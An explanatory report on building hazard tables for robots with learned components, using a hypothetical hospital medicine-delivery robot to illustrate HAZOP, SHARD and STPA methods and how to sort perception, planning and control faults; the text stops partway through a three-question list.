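# Hazard tables for learning robots: tracing perception, planning and control faults to harm

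## What a hazard table is and the terms it uses

A hazard table is a working document in safety engineering, with one row for each way that using a machine can go wrong. Each row gives the cause, the consequence, who could get hurt, how serious the harm would be and what the designers will do about it. Engineers in the chemical and aerospace industries have drawn up such tables since at least the 1960s. Robots add a difficulty because many now run software whose behaviour is learned in training instead of being written line by line.

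Below is one finished row for a hypothetical robot that carries medicines around a hospital. In a real table the nine entries would sit side by side, but here each is on its own line.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use case | Deliver medicines from the pharmacy to a ward |
| Step | Drive along the ward corridor past parked trolleys |
| Deviation | The robot keeps its speed when a person steps out from behind a linen trolley |
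| Cause | The person detector misses someone whom the trolley half hides |
| Type of fault | Perception fault |
| Effect | The robot passes the trolley at 1.2 m/s (illustrative) and hits the person |
| Harm | Bruising, or a fall and a broken hip in a frail patient |
| Rating | Serious injury, occasional: high risk (illustrative) |
| Countermeasure | Cap the speed at 0.5 m/s (illustrative) beside anything that could hide a person; let the laser scanner trigger the brakes without waiting for the detector |

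The use case is one task the robot performs for someone, with its starting conditions, steps and end state. The step column identifies the moment in that task that the row covers, and the deviation is the departure from what the designers intended at that moment. The deviation describes behaviour that anyone standing in the corridor could see, while parts of the robot are named only under cause. The two are kept separate because one deviation usually has several possible causes. The robot could also keep its speed because it detected the person and chose to squeeze past, or because its brakes were worn. Each cause gets its own row, with a different type of fault and probably a different countermeasure.

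The effect is what the robot then does, and the harm is how that hurts someone. The table separates them because an effect can occur without harm. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, shows the difference in two rows for a robotic walking frame that helps elderly patients stand up. In one, the battery is too low but the robot still starts lifting, so the movement stops halfway and the patient may fall. In the other, the battery is fine but the robot registers it as low and refuses to start. The patient is confused, and the severity is listed as "none".

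Guiochet's table has twelve columns, including several for bookkeeping, such as line numbers and remarks, but none for the type of fault. Both battery rows give the cause as a hardware or software failure or a specification error. That is too coarse for a robot with learned parts, because "software failure" would cover faults in the detector, the navigation and the motor control, whose remedies have little in common. Hawkins's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* provides a precedent for separating them. It describes an approach to automated driving in which analysts search for deviations separately under perception, planning and action.

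The rating combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The countermeasure is a change to the robot or its use that removes the cause or limits the harm.

### The delivery robot

The robot in the row is hypothetical, and all its figures are illustrative. It is a cabinet on wheels, 1.2 m tall, with lockable drawers, and it weighs 100 kg fully loaded. Its top speed is 1.2 m/s, about walking pace.

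Two forward-facing cameras feed the person detector, a neural network that engineers trained on labelled images. Ten times a second, it outputs the position of every person it finds. A laser scanner 20 cm above the floor measures the distance to objects around the robot. The navigation policy, another neural network, takes in the detected people, the laser scan, the robot's place on a stored map and the destination, and outputs a speed and a direction. By trial and error in a simulator, it learned to slow down for people and stay 1 m away from them, and to pass walls and parked trolleys at full speed with 20 cm to spare. A motor controller, ordinary hand-written software, turns the speed and direction into commands to the wheels and brakes. A bumper cuts the motors on contact, and the robot has a red stop button on top. Both networks stay fixed after release unless the manufacturer installs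 an update.

In this row, the detector misses a person who is half behind a trolley, so the policy receives only a laser outline that looks like more trolley. The robot passes at full speed with 20 cm of clearance, and the person then steps into its path.

The robot travels v·t + v²/(2a) before it stops, where v is its speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is its deceleration. With a delay of 0.4 s and braking at 1 m/s², it needs 1.2 m to stop from its full speed of 1.2 m/s (0.48 m during the delay and 0.72 m while braking), and about 0.33 m from the capped speed of 0.5 m/s. The cap also cuts the robot's kinetic energy from 72 J to 12.5 J, which makes any collision that still happens milder, but it doesn't help the detector find people.

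Pharmacists load the robot, nurses unload it and a technician looks after it. The people most exposed to it are patients on walking frames, visitors, children, cleaners and porters pushing beds, none of whom have a part in the delivery. The robot works day and night in the corridors and lifts between the pharmacy and four wards. Those places, people, objects and conditions make up its operational domain, the surroundings in which its designers intend it to work.

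### Harm, hazard, fault and failure

Standards differ on what counts as harm. Electropedia's entry *harm* (2013), part of the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), includes injury to people and damage to property or the environment. ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, covers only harm to people, as does the draft revision in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025). The revision is still in progress, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a July 2026 draft that was open for comment until mid-September. The table uses the wider IEC meaning because a hospital robot can also ruin a batch of medicines or drive through a glass door.

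Sources define "hazard" differently. The ISO draft defines it as a "potential source of harm", which may be present all the time, as moving parts are. By that definition, a 100 kg robot rolling down a corridor is a hazard even when everything works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surroundings, where a loss can involve anything the people concerned value, including a mission or a reputation. It must also be a state the designers want to prevent. An aircraft in flight is therefore not a hazard, because aircraft are meant to fly. By the same reasoning, a moving delivery robot is not a hazard, but a robot closer to a person than its stopping distance is.

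Neither usage is wrong, but a team that mixes them will list "robot moves" alongside "robot too close to a patient", which need different treatment. This table uses the ISO wording, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, and applies it narrowly to cases such as a robot moving towards a person it will not avoid. Leveson and Thomas also warn against including component faults in the hazard. "Detector failure" is a cause, and listing it as a hazard tends to hide the other ways the same collision could happen.

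A failure is the event of losing the ability to perform as required, while a fault is the condition of being unable to perform as required because of something internal. According to a note in Electropedia's entry for *fault* (2015), some faults result from deficiencies in specification, design or manufacture, so a machine can have a fault from its first day without anything having worn out or broken. A failure mode is the way something fails. Electropedia's examples are a valve that "does not open" and, for software, a timeout that fires too early. The person detector's failure modes include missing a person, reporting one late, and reporting one who is not there.

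A learned component is a part of the robot's software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. The robot's learned components are the detector and the navigation policy, but not the motor controller.

### Sense, understand, decide, act

A robot runs in a loop. It senses its surroundings, works out what is there, decides what to do and acts, and its actions change what it senses next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes the same cycle in engineering terms: sensors supply observations, models select actions, controllers compute commands and motors apply them to the body.

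Perception covers sensing and understanding. It produces the belief state, which is what the robot takes to be true of its surroundings. In a perception fault, this belief is wrong, missing or late. Planning covers deciding what to do. In a planning fault, the belief was good enough but the robot chose an unsafe action or path. Control covers acting. In a control fault, the chosen action was safe but the robot's body did not carry it out as chosen. "Fault" has a looser meaning here than in the IEC vocabulary, because it includes wrong beliefs that can occur even when every part of the robot performs to specification.

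Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that the line between understanding and deciding can be hard to draw. For a mobile robot, they count detecting an object as understanding, and choosing whether to slow down or steer round it as deciding. By this rule, the delivery robot's person detector handles understanding and its navigation policy handles deciding, although some of the understanding also happens inside the policy because it reads the laser scan directly.

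An outcome alone does not show which type of fault caused it. Gao and colleagues imagine a robot whose gripper closes on a cup but fails to pick it up. In this report's terms, the cause could be a perception fault (the estimate of the cup's position was out of date), a planning fault (the grasp was a poor choice for that cup) or a control fault (the movement came too late). Telling these apart takes evidence from inside the robot.

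For this reason Hawkins and colleagues leave the robot's beliefs out of their description of what went wrong. They define a hazardous scenario as a task, a state of the surroundings and a decision that together could lead to harm. In the example row, the robot is driving along the ward corridor, a person steps out from behind a trolley, and the robot keeps its speed. What the robot believed at that moment is only a hypothesis about why it kept its speed, and belongs under cause in the table.

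### The three methods behind the table

The cause column draws most on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail, then traces the effects of each failure, first on the neighbouring parts and then on the whole machine. IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) describes these as local and global effects. On the delivery robot, the failure mode "misses a person" has the local effect that the policy's input contains no person to avoid, and the global effect that the robot does not slow. A variant, FMECA, adds a ranking by criticality. The US armed forces developed an early form of FMEA in the 1940s to make munitions more reliable, and the aerospace industry formalised it in the 1960s. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced a naval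 version from 1974.

The step and deviation columns come from the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which looks for departures from what the designers intended. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), it began at the British chemical company ICI in the early 1960s, when three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a new phenol plant. ICI kept refining the method. The first course open to outsiders ran in 1974, shortly after the Flixborough disaster at a British chemical plant, and was full. Analysts combine each quantity in the process with a guide word, a prompt such as "more" or "reverse", so that "flow" and "reverse" together suggest product running backwards through a pipe. For robots, Guiochet applied the guide words to the conditions and messages in a description of the robot's tasks.

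Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is the youngest of the three and grew out of an accident model by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2004). It treats safety as a problem of control rather than viewing an accident as a chain of events, though Leveson granted that the chain-of-events view works well when physical components fail. In the version that Leveson and Thomas teach, the analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the system as a set of control loops, identifies commands that would lead to a hazard, and works out how each could arise. Such a command is called an unsafe control action, and the term also covers a missing command that would lead to a hazard. The delivery robot has an unsafe control action whenever its policy does not command braking with a person inside the stopping distance.

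Including FMEA among the three methods needs some defence. Hawkins reports that it has not proved particularly effective for automated driving, mainly because there are so many situations to consider. Engineers in that field mostly use HAZOP and STPA. This is a good reason not to search for hazards with FMEA alone, but it matters less once a use case and a step have fixed the situation and the only remaining question is which component could have produced the deviation. HAZOP and STPA can quickly generate a lot of paperwork. Hawkins cites an analysis of an automated lane-centring system in which HAZOP, applied component by component, yielded 113 hazardous malfunctions and STPA yielded more than 1,000 causal factors. These are counts of different things, so they do not rank the methods.

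### Why learned components strain these methods

FMEA and HAZOP both compare what something does with what it should do. For a valve, the drawing and data sheet specify what it should do. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for judging whether a person detector, as a component, "performs as required", because nobody can list which arrangements of pixels are a person. Engineers instead supply thousands of labelled examples, and the network generalises from them in ways the engineers did not choose.

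Stating the intention for the whole robot avoids this problem. An observer can check "slow down near people" in a corridor, whatever happens inside the network, so the table begins with use cases rather than a parts list. STPA has less difficulty at this point because it starts from the hazard, but it becomes difficult at the end, when the analyst has to explain why a controller would issue the unsafe command. Hawkins calls this the most challenging step of the method because it relies so heavily on the analyst's engineering knowledge and experience, and a trained policy has no written decision logic to consult.

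Learned components, like ordinary software, can also go wrong when nothing is broken. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false signals. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't include it, and in Leveson and Thomas's account the engines cut out 40 metres above the surface even though no component had failed. Similarly, the network misses the half-hidden person in the ward corridor even though the cameras work and it computes exactly what it learned to compute.

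This undermines the arithmetic as well as the search. Adding up failure probabilities makes sense if failures happen at random, as those from bearing wear roughly do, but Leveson and Thomas point out that software does not meet that assumption. A detector that misses one person in a thousand on a test set (an illustrative figure) may miss the same half-hidden person every time. Its miss rate depends as much on the mix of pictures in the test set as on the detector.

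The last strain is that behaviour shifts with the surroundings. Gao and colleagues note that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes. Hawkins and colleagues give examples of how fine the relevant differences can be. Recording that an office has walls and doors is not enough, because a laser scanner may not pick up translucent ones. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too broad an entry, and children and adults need separate ones.

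The ISO draft's clause on identifying hazards now mentions the "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence. That wording suits machines that keep learning in service. The delivery robot does not keep learning, but its behaviour can still change from one week to the next. If the hospital replaces its low linen trolleys with tall ones that hide a person up to the shoulders, the detector will receive images unlike those it was trained on, and somebody has to reassess the table's row for the ward corridor even though nobody has changed the robot.

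## Describing the use case and finding deviations with guide words

Analysts find the deviations in a hazard table by going through a written description of the robot's work and asking, for each part, what could happen instead. Anything the description leaves out will usually be missing from the table too, so analysts put much of their care into writing it. Hawkins and colleagues describe, in a fixed order, what the robot does on its own, where it does it, which tasks it performs there, and which steps make up each task.

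### From the operational domain to the steps

The first step is to define the limits of the robot's abilities. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries small packages around an office but cannot load or unload them, so the design relies on a person to load them safely. The delivery robot has the same limit. If a pharmacist puts the wrong medicine in a drawer, the mistake falls within the use case, but improving the robot's networks will not prevent it.

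The next step is to define the operational domain. The safety analysis covers nothing outside it, so the domain should leave out only situations that the operator can prevent, even if leaving out more would make the analysis look manageable. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios* gives the example of a self-driving car that works inside York's outer ring road, but only in certain weather and at certain times of day, and never in pedestrianised areas, even at hours when vehicles may enter them. These limits are reasonable because the car's operator can enforce them. A hospital can likewise keep its robot off ramps by blocking them on the robot's stored map. But it cannot stop patients from falling over, so the domain must include people lying on the floor, even if the detector's training images contained none.

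For the delivery robot, the domain might look like this (all entries are illustrative).

| Part of the domain | Included | Excluded, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Pharmacy, lifts, corridors of four wards | Ramps and stairs: blocked on the stored map |
| People | Staff, visitors, children, patients on foot, in wheelchairs or in beds, people who have fallen | Nobody |
| Objects | Beds, drip stands, low linen trolleys, other robots | Tall linen trolleys: the hospital does not buy them |
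| Conditions | Day and night lighting, dry and freshly mopped floors | Power cuts: the robot stops when the corridor lights fail |

The designers then list six use cases: the robot delivers medicines, returns empty to the pharmacy, recharges, waits for help when it is stuck, clears the way in an emergency and lets a technician push it by hand. The last few are easy to forget, and each can lead to harm in its own way. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a complete list of operating scenarios is rarely if ever possible, so the team should write down the assumptions behind its list and may need to keep checking that they still hold. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having people with different kinds of experience review the scenarios, simulating the scenarios so that the reviewers picture the same thing, and comparing them with records from robots already in service.

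Guiochet provides a template for describing each use case. It has fields for the name, the people involved, the conditions that must hold before the task starts (preconditions), the normal course of events, the state at the end (postconditions), the main alternatives and exceptions, and requirements such as a speed limit.

To break the scenario into steps, Hawkins and colleagues first fix its start and end, often the event that triggers it and the moment it succeeds. They then list the steps in between and mark the understanding points and decision points. At an understanding point, the robot needs to know something about its surroundings, which the analyst writes as a yes-or-no question. At a decision point, the robot has to choose. Here is the medicine delivery in that form.

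| Step | What the robot must know | What it must choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A pharmacist loads the drawers and enters the ward | Are all the drawers locked? | – |
| 2. Leave the pharmacy | Is the doorway clear? | Go or wait |
| 3. Drive to the lift | Is anyone in or near the path? | Keep speed, slow down, steer round or stop |
| 4. Enter the lift | Is there room inside? | Enter or wait for the next one |
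| 5. Leave the lift | Is anyone crossing in front of the doors? | Go or wait |
| 6. Drive along the ward corridor past parked trolleys | Is anyone in or near the path? Could anything beside it hide a person? | Keep speed, slow down, steer round or stop |
| 7. Stop at the nurses' station | Is anyone standing where the robot will stop? | Where to stop |
| 8. A nurse unlocks and empties the drawers | Is the nurse's badge valid? | Unlock or stay locked |

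Step 6 has a problem that is visible before anyone applies a guide word, because no part of the robot determines the answer to its second question. The detector reports only people in view, and the navigation policy learned to pass parked trolleys at full speed.

### Encounters outside the task

The steps describe the delivery as the designers imagine it. In a real corridor the robot also meets people and things that have nothing to do with the delivery. Safety engineers call these encounters non-mission interactions. *Environmental hazard analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) argues that conventional methods, developed for automatic systems, do not help analysts find these interactions, even though they may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to deal with. The paper proposes new sets of guide words for finding them, which Dogramadzi and colleagues applied in several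 small trials at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011 and 2012. *Towards an ontological framework for environmental survey hazard analysis of autonomous systems* (Caleb-Solly and Harper) reports further work on this kind of analysis.

A simple way to look for such encounters is to go through the operational domain entry by entry and ask what would happen if the robot met each one at each step of the task. A visitor may step in front of the robot to ask for directions, or a child may climb on it. Two delivery robots may meet in a narrow corridor and each wait for the other, which is harmless unless they block a resuscitation team.

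In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, the wheels slip on a wet floor, braking is weaker and the robot hits whatever is in front of it faster than expected. As an illustration, if a freshly mopped floor halves the delivery robot's braking from 1 m/s² to 0.5 m/s², its stopping distance from full speed grows from 1.2 m to 1.92 m. At the capped speed of 0.5 m/s, the distance grows only from about 0.33 m to 0.45 m, so the cap that the designers wanted because of trolleys also helps on wet floors.

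Analysts can consider bystanders and still overlook harm to them. In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) analysed a robot that helps people put on shoes and jackets. Their analysis treated other people mainly as a source of distraction or injury to the user. When they reviewed it, they noted that it did not cover harm to relatives or pets who came within the robot's reach.

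### HAZOP-UML

Once the description is written, the analyst can look for deviations. A HAZOP depends heavily on choosing the right things to combine with the guide words, but a robot's task, unlike a chemical process, has no ready-made list of quantities. Guiochet's HAZOP-UML takes the list from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a graphical notation that software engineers already use to describe systems.

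The method starts with the conditions attached to a use case. Besides preconditions and postconditions, Guiochet adds invariants, which must stay true throughout the task. The running example is the robotic walking frame mentioned earlier, from the French project MIRAS. Its standing-up use case has nine conditions.

| Kind | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The patient is sitting down; the robot is waiting to start the operation; the battery has enough charge to help the patient up and down again; the robot is in front of the patient |
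| Postconditions | The patient is standing; the robot is in the mode in which it yields to the patient's push |
| Invariants | The patient holds both handles; the robot is in standing-up mode; the patient's physiological readings are acceptable |

The analyst combines every condition with each of six guide words, which have fixed meanings. The right-hand column below shows them applied to one example invariant.

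| Guide word | Meaning for a condition | "The patient holds both handles" |
|---|---|---|
| No/none | Nothing checks the condition | The robot lifts without checking for hands |
| Other than | The robot takes it as true when it is false, or the reverse | One hand has slipped off but the robot registers two |
| As well as | The check is right, but something unexpected is also true | Both hands are in place and a visitor is pulling the patient up too |
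| Part of | The check covers only part of the condition | The robot checks only the left handle |
| Early | The check comes too soon | The robot checks, the patient lets go, and then it lifts |
| Late | The check comes too late | The robot registers the lost grip when the patient is already falling |

Nine conditions and six guide words make 54 candidate deviations. For example, combining "no" with "The robot is in front of the patient" describes a robot that is out of position when the patient tries to stand. The patient strains and may fall, which Guiochet treats as catastrophic. The two battery rows described earlier come from the same grid, under "no" and "other than". Two analysts may interpret the same guide word differently, but this doesn't concern Guiochet, because the aim is to find the hazards, whichever word leads to them.

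The method applies easily to the delivery robot. One invariant should be that the robot can always stop before it reaches a person. Applying the guide word "other than" to this invariant gives a deviation in which the robot treats the way ahead as safe when somebody is standing half behind a trolley.

Conditions give little information about the order of events, so the second part of the method uses sequence diagrams. Each diagram shows one run of the task as a series of messages between the people and the robot, with time running down the page. A message can be a button press, a spoken command or a physical push. For example, the patient begins the standing-up operation by putting force on the handles. For each message, the analyst considers its place in the order, its timing, its sender and receiver, any condition on sending it, and its content. Each of these properties has its own guide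 words, giving 29 combinations of property and guide word per message. "Reverse" applied to the order means that two messages arrive in the wrong order. "More" applied to the content could mean that the patient pushes harder than the designers intended.

The last part covers the robot's operating modes and the changes between them, shown in a state machine diagram. An event triggers each change, sometimes only if a condition holds, and an action may follow. The analyst asks what happens if a change doesn't occur, occurs without its trigger or leads to the wrong mode, or if the action is late, incomplete or too strong. For the delivery robot, the analyst would ask whether it can go from "stopped after a collision" back to "driving" merely because the bumper has sprung back.

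Guiochet also advises analysts to treat the robot as a whole when drawing the diagrams, because some engineers draw its mechanical parts as an outside actor and study only the controller. They should leave internal components out of the sequence diagrams, avoid mixing levels of detail, and draw a separate diagram for each alternative course of events.

### What the HAZOP-UML trials found

Guiochet reports results from three projects. MIRAS concerned the walking frame, while PHRIENDS and SAPHARI both concerned a robot arm on a mobile base that works among people in a factory. In each project, one analyst trained in the method drew the diagrams, had specialists check them and then worked through the guide words. A second member of the laboratory revised the tables, and the specialists reviewed the resulting hazards and recommendations. The counts below combine the use cases and the sequence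 diagrams.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Candidate deviations from conditions | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Candidate deviations from messages | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Deviations the analyst could interpret | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Distinct hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

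Each study took less than half a person-month and two or three rounds of revision, and Guiochet concludes that the number of combinations stayed manageable. Half a person-month is about ten working days, which for SAPHARI leaves under two minutes per candidate, so the analyst must have dismissed most of them at a glance.

The share of candidate deviations that analysts could interpret also varies a lot. It was 45% for the PHRIENDS analyst and 6% for the SAPHARI analyst, although the two robots did similar work. Perhaps the SAPHARI analyst skipped deviations that repeated earlier ones, or the two analysts had different ideas of what was worth writing down. The counts are not enough to explain the difference, but they suggest that the number of rows in a table is a poor measure of its quality, since SAPHARI had the fewest interpreted deviations and the most hazards.

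The best evidence for the method comes from MIRAS, where a safety analyst and robotics experts also held a workshop for a preliminary hazard analysis. They identified 6 of the 16 hazards in the final list. HAZOP-UML identified those six and ten more, including a collision with someone other than the patient and a robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The difference is large, although the comparison was not neutral because the laboratory was testing its own method. Guiochet also accepts that nobody can formally prove the guide words sufficient.

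The MIRAS figures also give some idea of where time is best spent. The use-case conditions alone yielded 14 of the 16 hazards from 317 candidates, while the messages yielded 13 from 676. Each yielded hazards that the other missed. The state machine, with 19 transitions and 215 candidates, added no new hazards, but 161 of its deviations led to recommendations, and Guiochet thinks it is worth analysing for those recommendations.

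In PHRIENDS, Guiochet also counted how often each guide word produced something. "Other than" did so in all 95 cases when applied to conditions, while "late" did so in only 3 of 39 and "early" in 9 of 40. ("Other than" covers two opposite mistakes, so there can be more cases than conditions.) "Early" and "late" each produced something in 28 of 91 cases when applied to the timing of messages. Words about time are evidently more useful for the robot's actions than for conditions that hold or don't.

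Guiochet acknowledges three limits. The method covers hazards that arise from the robot's tasks, not general machine hazards such as electrocution. Turning a completed table into a sensible list of hazards takes an experienced analyst, because the same event can appear as a cause in one line and a consequence in another. The diagrams also do not record the surroundings, so the same scenario looks identical in bright and dim light even though the deviations may differ. This last limit is the most serious for a robot with a learned person detector, and it is a good reason to consult the description of the operational domain while applying the guide words.

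### SHARD

Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design, or SHARD, is a variant of HAZOP for computer-based systems. It has only five guide words, which originally described what can go wrong when one component passes information to another. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapted them to a "robotic service", meaning anything the robot senses, decides or does to help its user. The table below gives illustrative examples for one such service, slowing down for a person near the path.

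| Guide word | Meaning for a robot | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot does not perform the service when it should | It does not slow down |
| Commission | It performs the service without a valid reason | It brakes hard for a coat on a hook, and a porter behind walks into it |
| Early | It performs the service too soon | It slows far ahead of the person and holds up a bed |
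| Late | It performs the service too late | It starts to slow when the person is already within its stopping distance |
| Value | The information or the physical output is wrong | It slows to 1.0 m/s when it should slow to 0.5 m/s |

A SHARD table has columns for the guide word, the deviation, possible causes, effects, detection and protection, and design recommendations. Stefanakos and colleagues added a hazard level, from "annoyance" to "high". Their robot has two arms that support patients with weak upper bodies during a breast X-ray. The five rows below, slightly shortened, cover the step in which the arms move the patient into position.

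| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Effects | Detection and protection | Recommendation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The arm does not move when expected | Drive disabled; emergency stop active; communication fault | The session stalls with the patient held uncomfortably | Clear fault message; alert to the operator | Guide the operator through recovery | Medium |
| Commission | The arm moves without authorisation | Spurious command; outdated path; mis-click | The patient is startled or at risk of contact | Confirmation before motion; limits on speed and force | Require the operator's confirmation; enforce protective zones | High |
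| Early | The arm moves before all checks are complete | Patient not confirmed ready; posture check pending | The patient is unprepared for the movement | Block on motion until all prerequisites hold | Tie motor power to readiness, valid posture and consent | High |
| Late | The arm starts later than expected | Processing or communication delay | More discomfort; slower session | Monitoring of the delay; alert to the operator | Give arm commands priority | Annoyance |
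| Value | The angles, speed or limits are wrong | Calibration error; mixed-up units | Excessive force, overreach or misalignment | Automatic stop on abnormal force or position | Calibrate regularly; set cautious defaults; preview the motion | High |

These are good rows. Someone who has never seen the robot can picture each deviation, and the effects reach the patient.

Not every guide word applies to every step. Stefanakos and colleagues point out that for a purely logical check, "early" and "late" mostly reduce to a wrong or missing answer. Their check on whether a planned path is valid therefore has rows only for omission, commission and value. Their check for faults keeps all five guide words, because the arms may keep moving until it raises the alarm. The same reasoning applies to most of the delivery robot's checks, since the robot is usually moving while it makes them and, at 1.2 m/s,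 travels 12 cm during a delay of a tenth of a second.

The five words also miss effects that build up through repetition. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues propose adding "periodically", and their example is a person who gets help so often that they come to depend on it. For the delivery robot, the word might lead an analyst to consider a patient woken every night by the robot passing the door, a problem that would not show up in the analysis of a single trip.

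HAZOP-UML and SHARD overlap a good deal, so a small team need not run both in full. Because timing words were of so little use for conditions in PHRIENDS, the team could reasonably apply SHARD's five words to the steps, and "no", "other than" and "part of" to the preconditions, postconditions and invariants.

### Three rows for the delivery robot

The rows below come from applying SHARD's guide words to steps 5, 6 and 7 of the medicine delivery. The first is the familiar trolley row, now with the guide word that leads to it. The team can add the fault type, rating and countermeasure once it agrees on what happens. All figures are illustrative.

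| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Drive along the ward corridor past parked trolleys | Omission | The robot keeps its speed when a person steps out from behind a linen trolley | The person detector misses someone whom the trolley half hides | The robot passes the trolley at 1.2 m/s and hits the person | Bruising, or a fall and a broken hip in a frail patient |
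| 5. Leave the lift | Early | The robot sets off while a patient on a walking frame is still crossing in front of the doors | The navigation policy expects the patient to move at normal walking pace | The robot's front corner catches the frame | A fall, possibly with a head injury |
| 7. Stop at the nurses' station | Value | The robot brakes but takes 1.92 m to stop instead of 1.2 m | The wheels slip on a freshly mopped floor | The robot slides into a nurse standing at the desk | Bruised legs, or a foot crushed against the desk |

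### How much detail to include

An inexperienced team might have written the first row with "navigation" as the step, "robot does not avoid obstacle" as the deviation, "AI error" as the cause and "unsafe situation" as the effect. That row would be true but too vague to act on. "Navigation" covers the lift, the corridor and the nurses' station, which need different countermeasures. "AI error" is as broad as the "software failure" in the battery rows. "Unsafe situation" could mean a bruise or a death, so nobody can rate its severity.

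A vague effect is the easiest of these to spot, and it appears in published tables too. In one of Stefanakos and colleagues' rows, the robot detects the wrong posture, and the effect is that the system records an incorrect posture state. The hazard level is "high", but the row describes only the software's state, so the reader has to guess at the harm. Presumably the arms then push the patient the wrong way, and later rows do deal with unsafe paths. Guiochet's table makes this omission harder because it has separate columns for effects on the task and effects in the real world.

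Too much detail, however, can create more rows than a team can usefully analyse. As an illustration, with eight steps and five guide words, the medicine delivery has 40 candidate deviations, and six use cases of that size have 240. Analysing each deviation separately for four kinds of people, two kinds of floor and two levels of lighting multiplies the total by 16, to 3,840. At two minutes each, the work takes 128 hours, or 16 working days, and most of the rows will be repetitive. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an over-detailed operational domain can make the analysis intractable in this way. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues ended up with 105 entries for the dressing robot's own errors, some marked "not applicable", and another 41 for the user's. They had still left out relatives and pets, and they expected the number of possible hazards to explode if real homes were covered properly.

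There is no formula for the right level of detail, but a practical test is whether a distinction would change anything in the row. Wet and dry floors need separate rows at the nurses' station, where they change the robot's stopping distance, but not when the robot is standing still with its drawers open. Lighting matters wherever the robot relies on its cameras, but hardly at all when the bumper cuts the motors. By the same test, a new step begins when the robot has to determine something new or choose between new options.

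It also helps in deciding which rows to merge. In MIRAS, a fall caused by the robot came up 98 times across the three kinds of diagram. Guiochet counted it as one hazard but kept it separate from falls the robot did not cause, because the two called for different treatment. A team building a table for the delivery robot can merge rows provided they share a cause and a countermeasure as well as an injury.

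## Telling a perception fault from a planning or control fault

Guide words help analysts find things a robot might do wrong, but not which part of the robot would be responsible. To identify that part, the University of York's SACE guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, examines one decision at a time. The analyst lists the robot's options and works out what each would lead to, given both the actual scene in front of the robot and the robot's internal model of it.

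### Crossing truth, belief and choice

In the guidance's example, a robot is following a planned path. There may or may not be an object in its way, and the robot may or may not believe there is one. It can keep its speed, slow down, change path or stop. Two true states, two beliefs and four options give 16 combinations. The published table is an extract with nine of them, and it omits every case in which the robot believes in an object that is not there. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) includes those cases in applying the method to robots that deliver packages in a university building.

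Here are all 16 combinations for the delivery robot as it approaches the linen trolley. If someone is half behind the trolley, they step out when the robot is 1 m away (all figures are illustrative).

| Is someone there? | Does the robot believe so? | Keep speed | Slow to 0.5 m/s | Steer round | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Stops in time | Passes at a safe distance | Safe, but may block a bed |
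| Yes | No | Collision | Stops in time, by luck | Passes safely, by luck | Safe by luck, but may block a bed |
| No | Yes | No harm this time | Slower delivery | Needless detour | Sudden stop; a porter behind may walk into it |
| No | No | Normal delivery | Slower delivery | Needless detour | Needless stop; may block a bed |

"By luck" means that the robot acted safely for an unrelated reason, such as avoiding another person further along. Hawkins and colleagues mark a change of path in the second row as "not possible", presumably because a robot has no reason to avoid something it does not believe is there. Osborne and colleagues treat it as safe but based on a mistaken understanding. Their version is more useful because a safe outcome reached by luck still reveals a perception fault.

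In the third row, if the robot believes somebody is there and keeps its speed, nobody gets hurt because the corridor is empty. But the policy did not respond to what the robot took to be a person, and next time the person may be real. Osborne and colleagues call this outcome safe but attribute it to a bug in path planning. A team that records only harmful outcomes would miss this bug.

Osborne and colleagues derived 32 safety requirements for their robots from this analysis and a HAZOP limited to the points that could lead to a hazardous decision. They then ran a full HAZOP-UML on the same use case, which produced 834 lines but no further requirements for the robots. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one type of robot in one building, and the same team did both analyses.

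### The sorting rule

The "keep speed" column has two collisions. In one, the robot kept its speed because it wrongly believed nobody was there. This is a perception fault, since keeping speed was a reasonable choice given that belief. In the other, the robot believed somebody was there and kept its speed anyway, which is a planning fault. Control faults do not appear in the grid because its columns list the robot's choices, not its movements. If the robot chose to stop but its body did not stop as chosen, the fault is in control.

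To sort a fault, the analyst asks three questions:

1. Was the robot's belief accurate enough, and early enough, for a safe choice?
2. Would the chosen action have been safe if the belief had been true?
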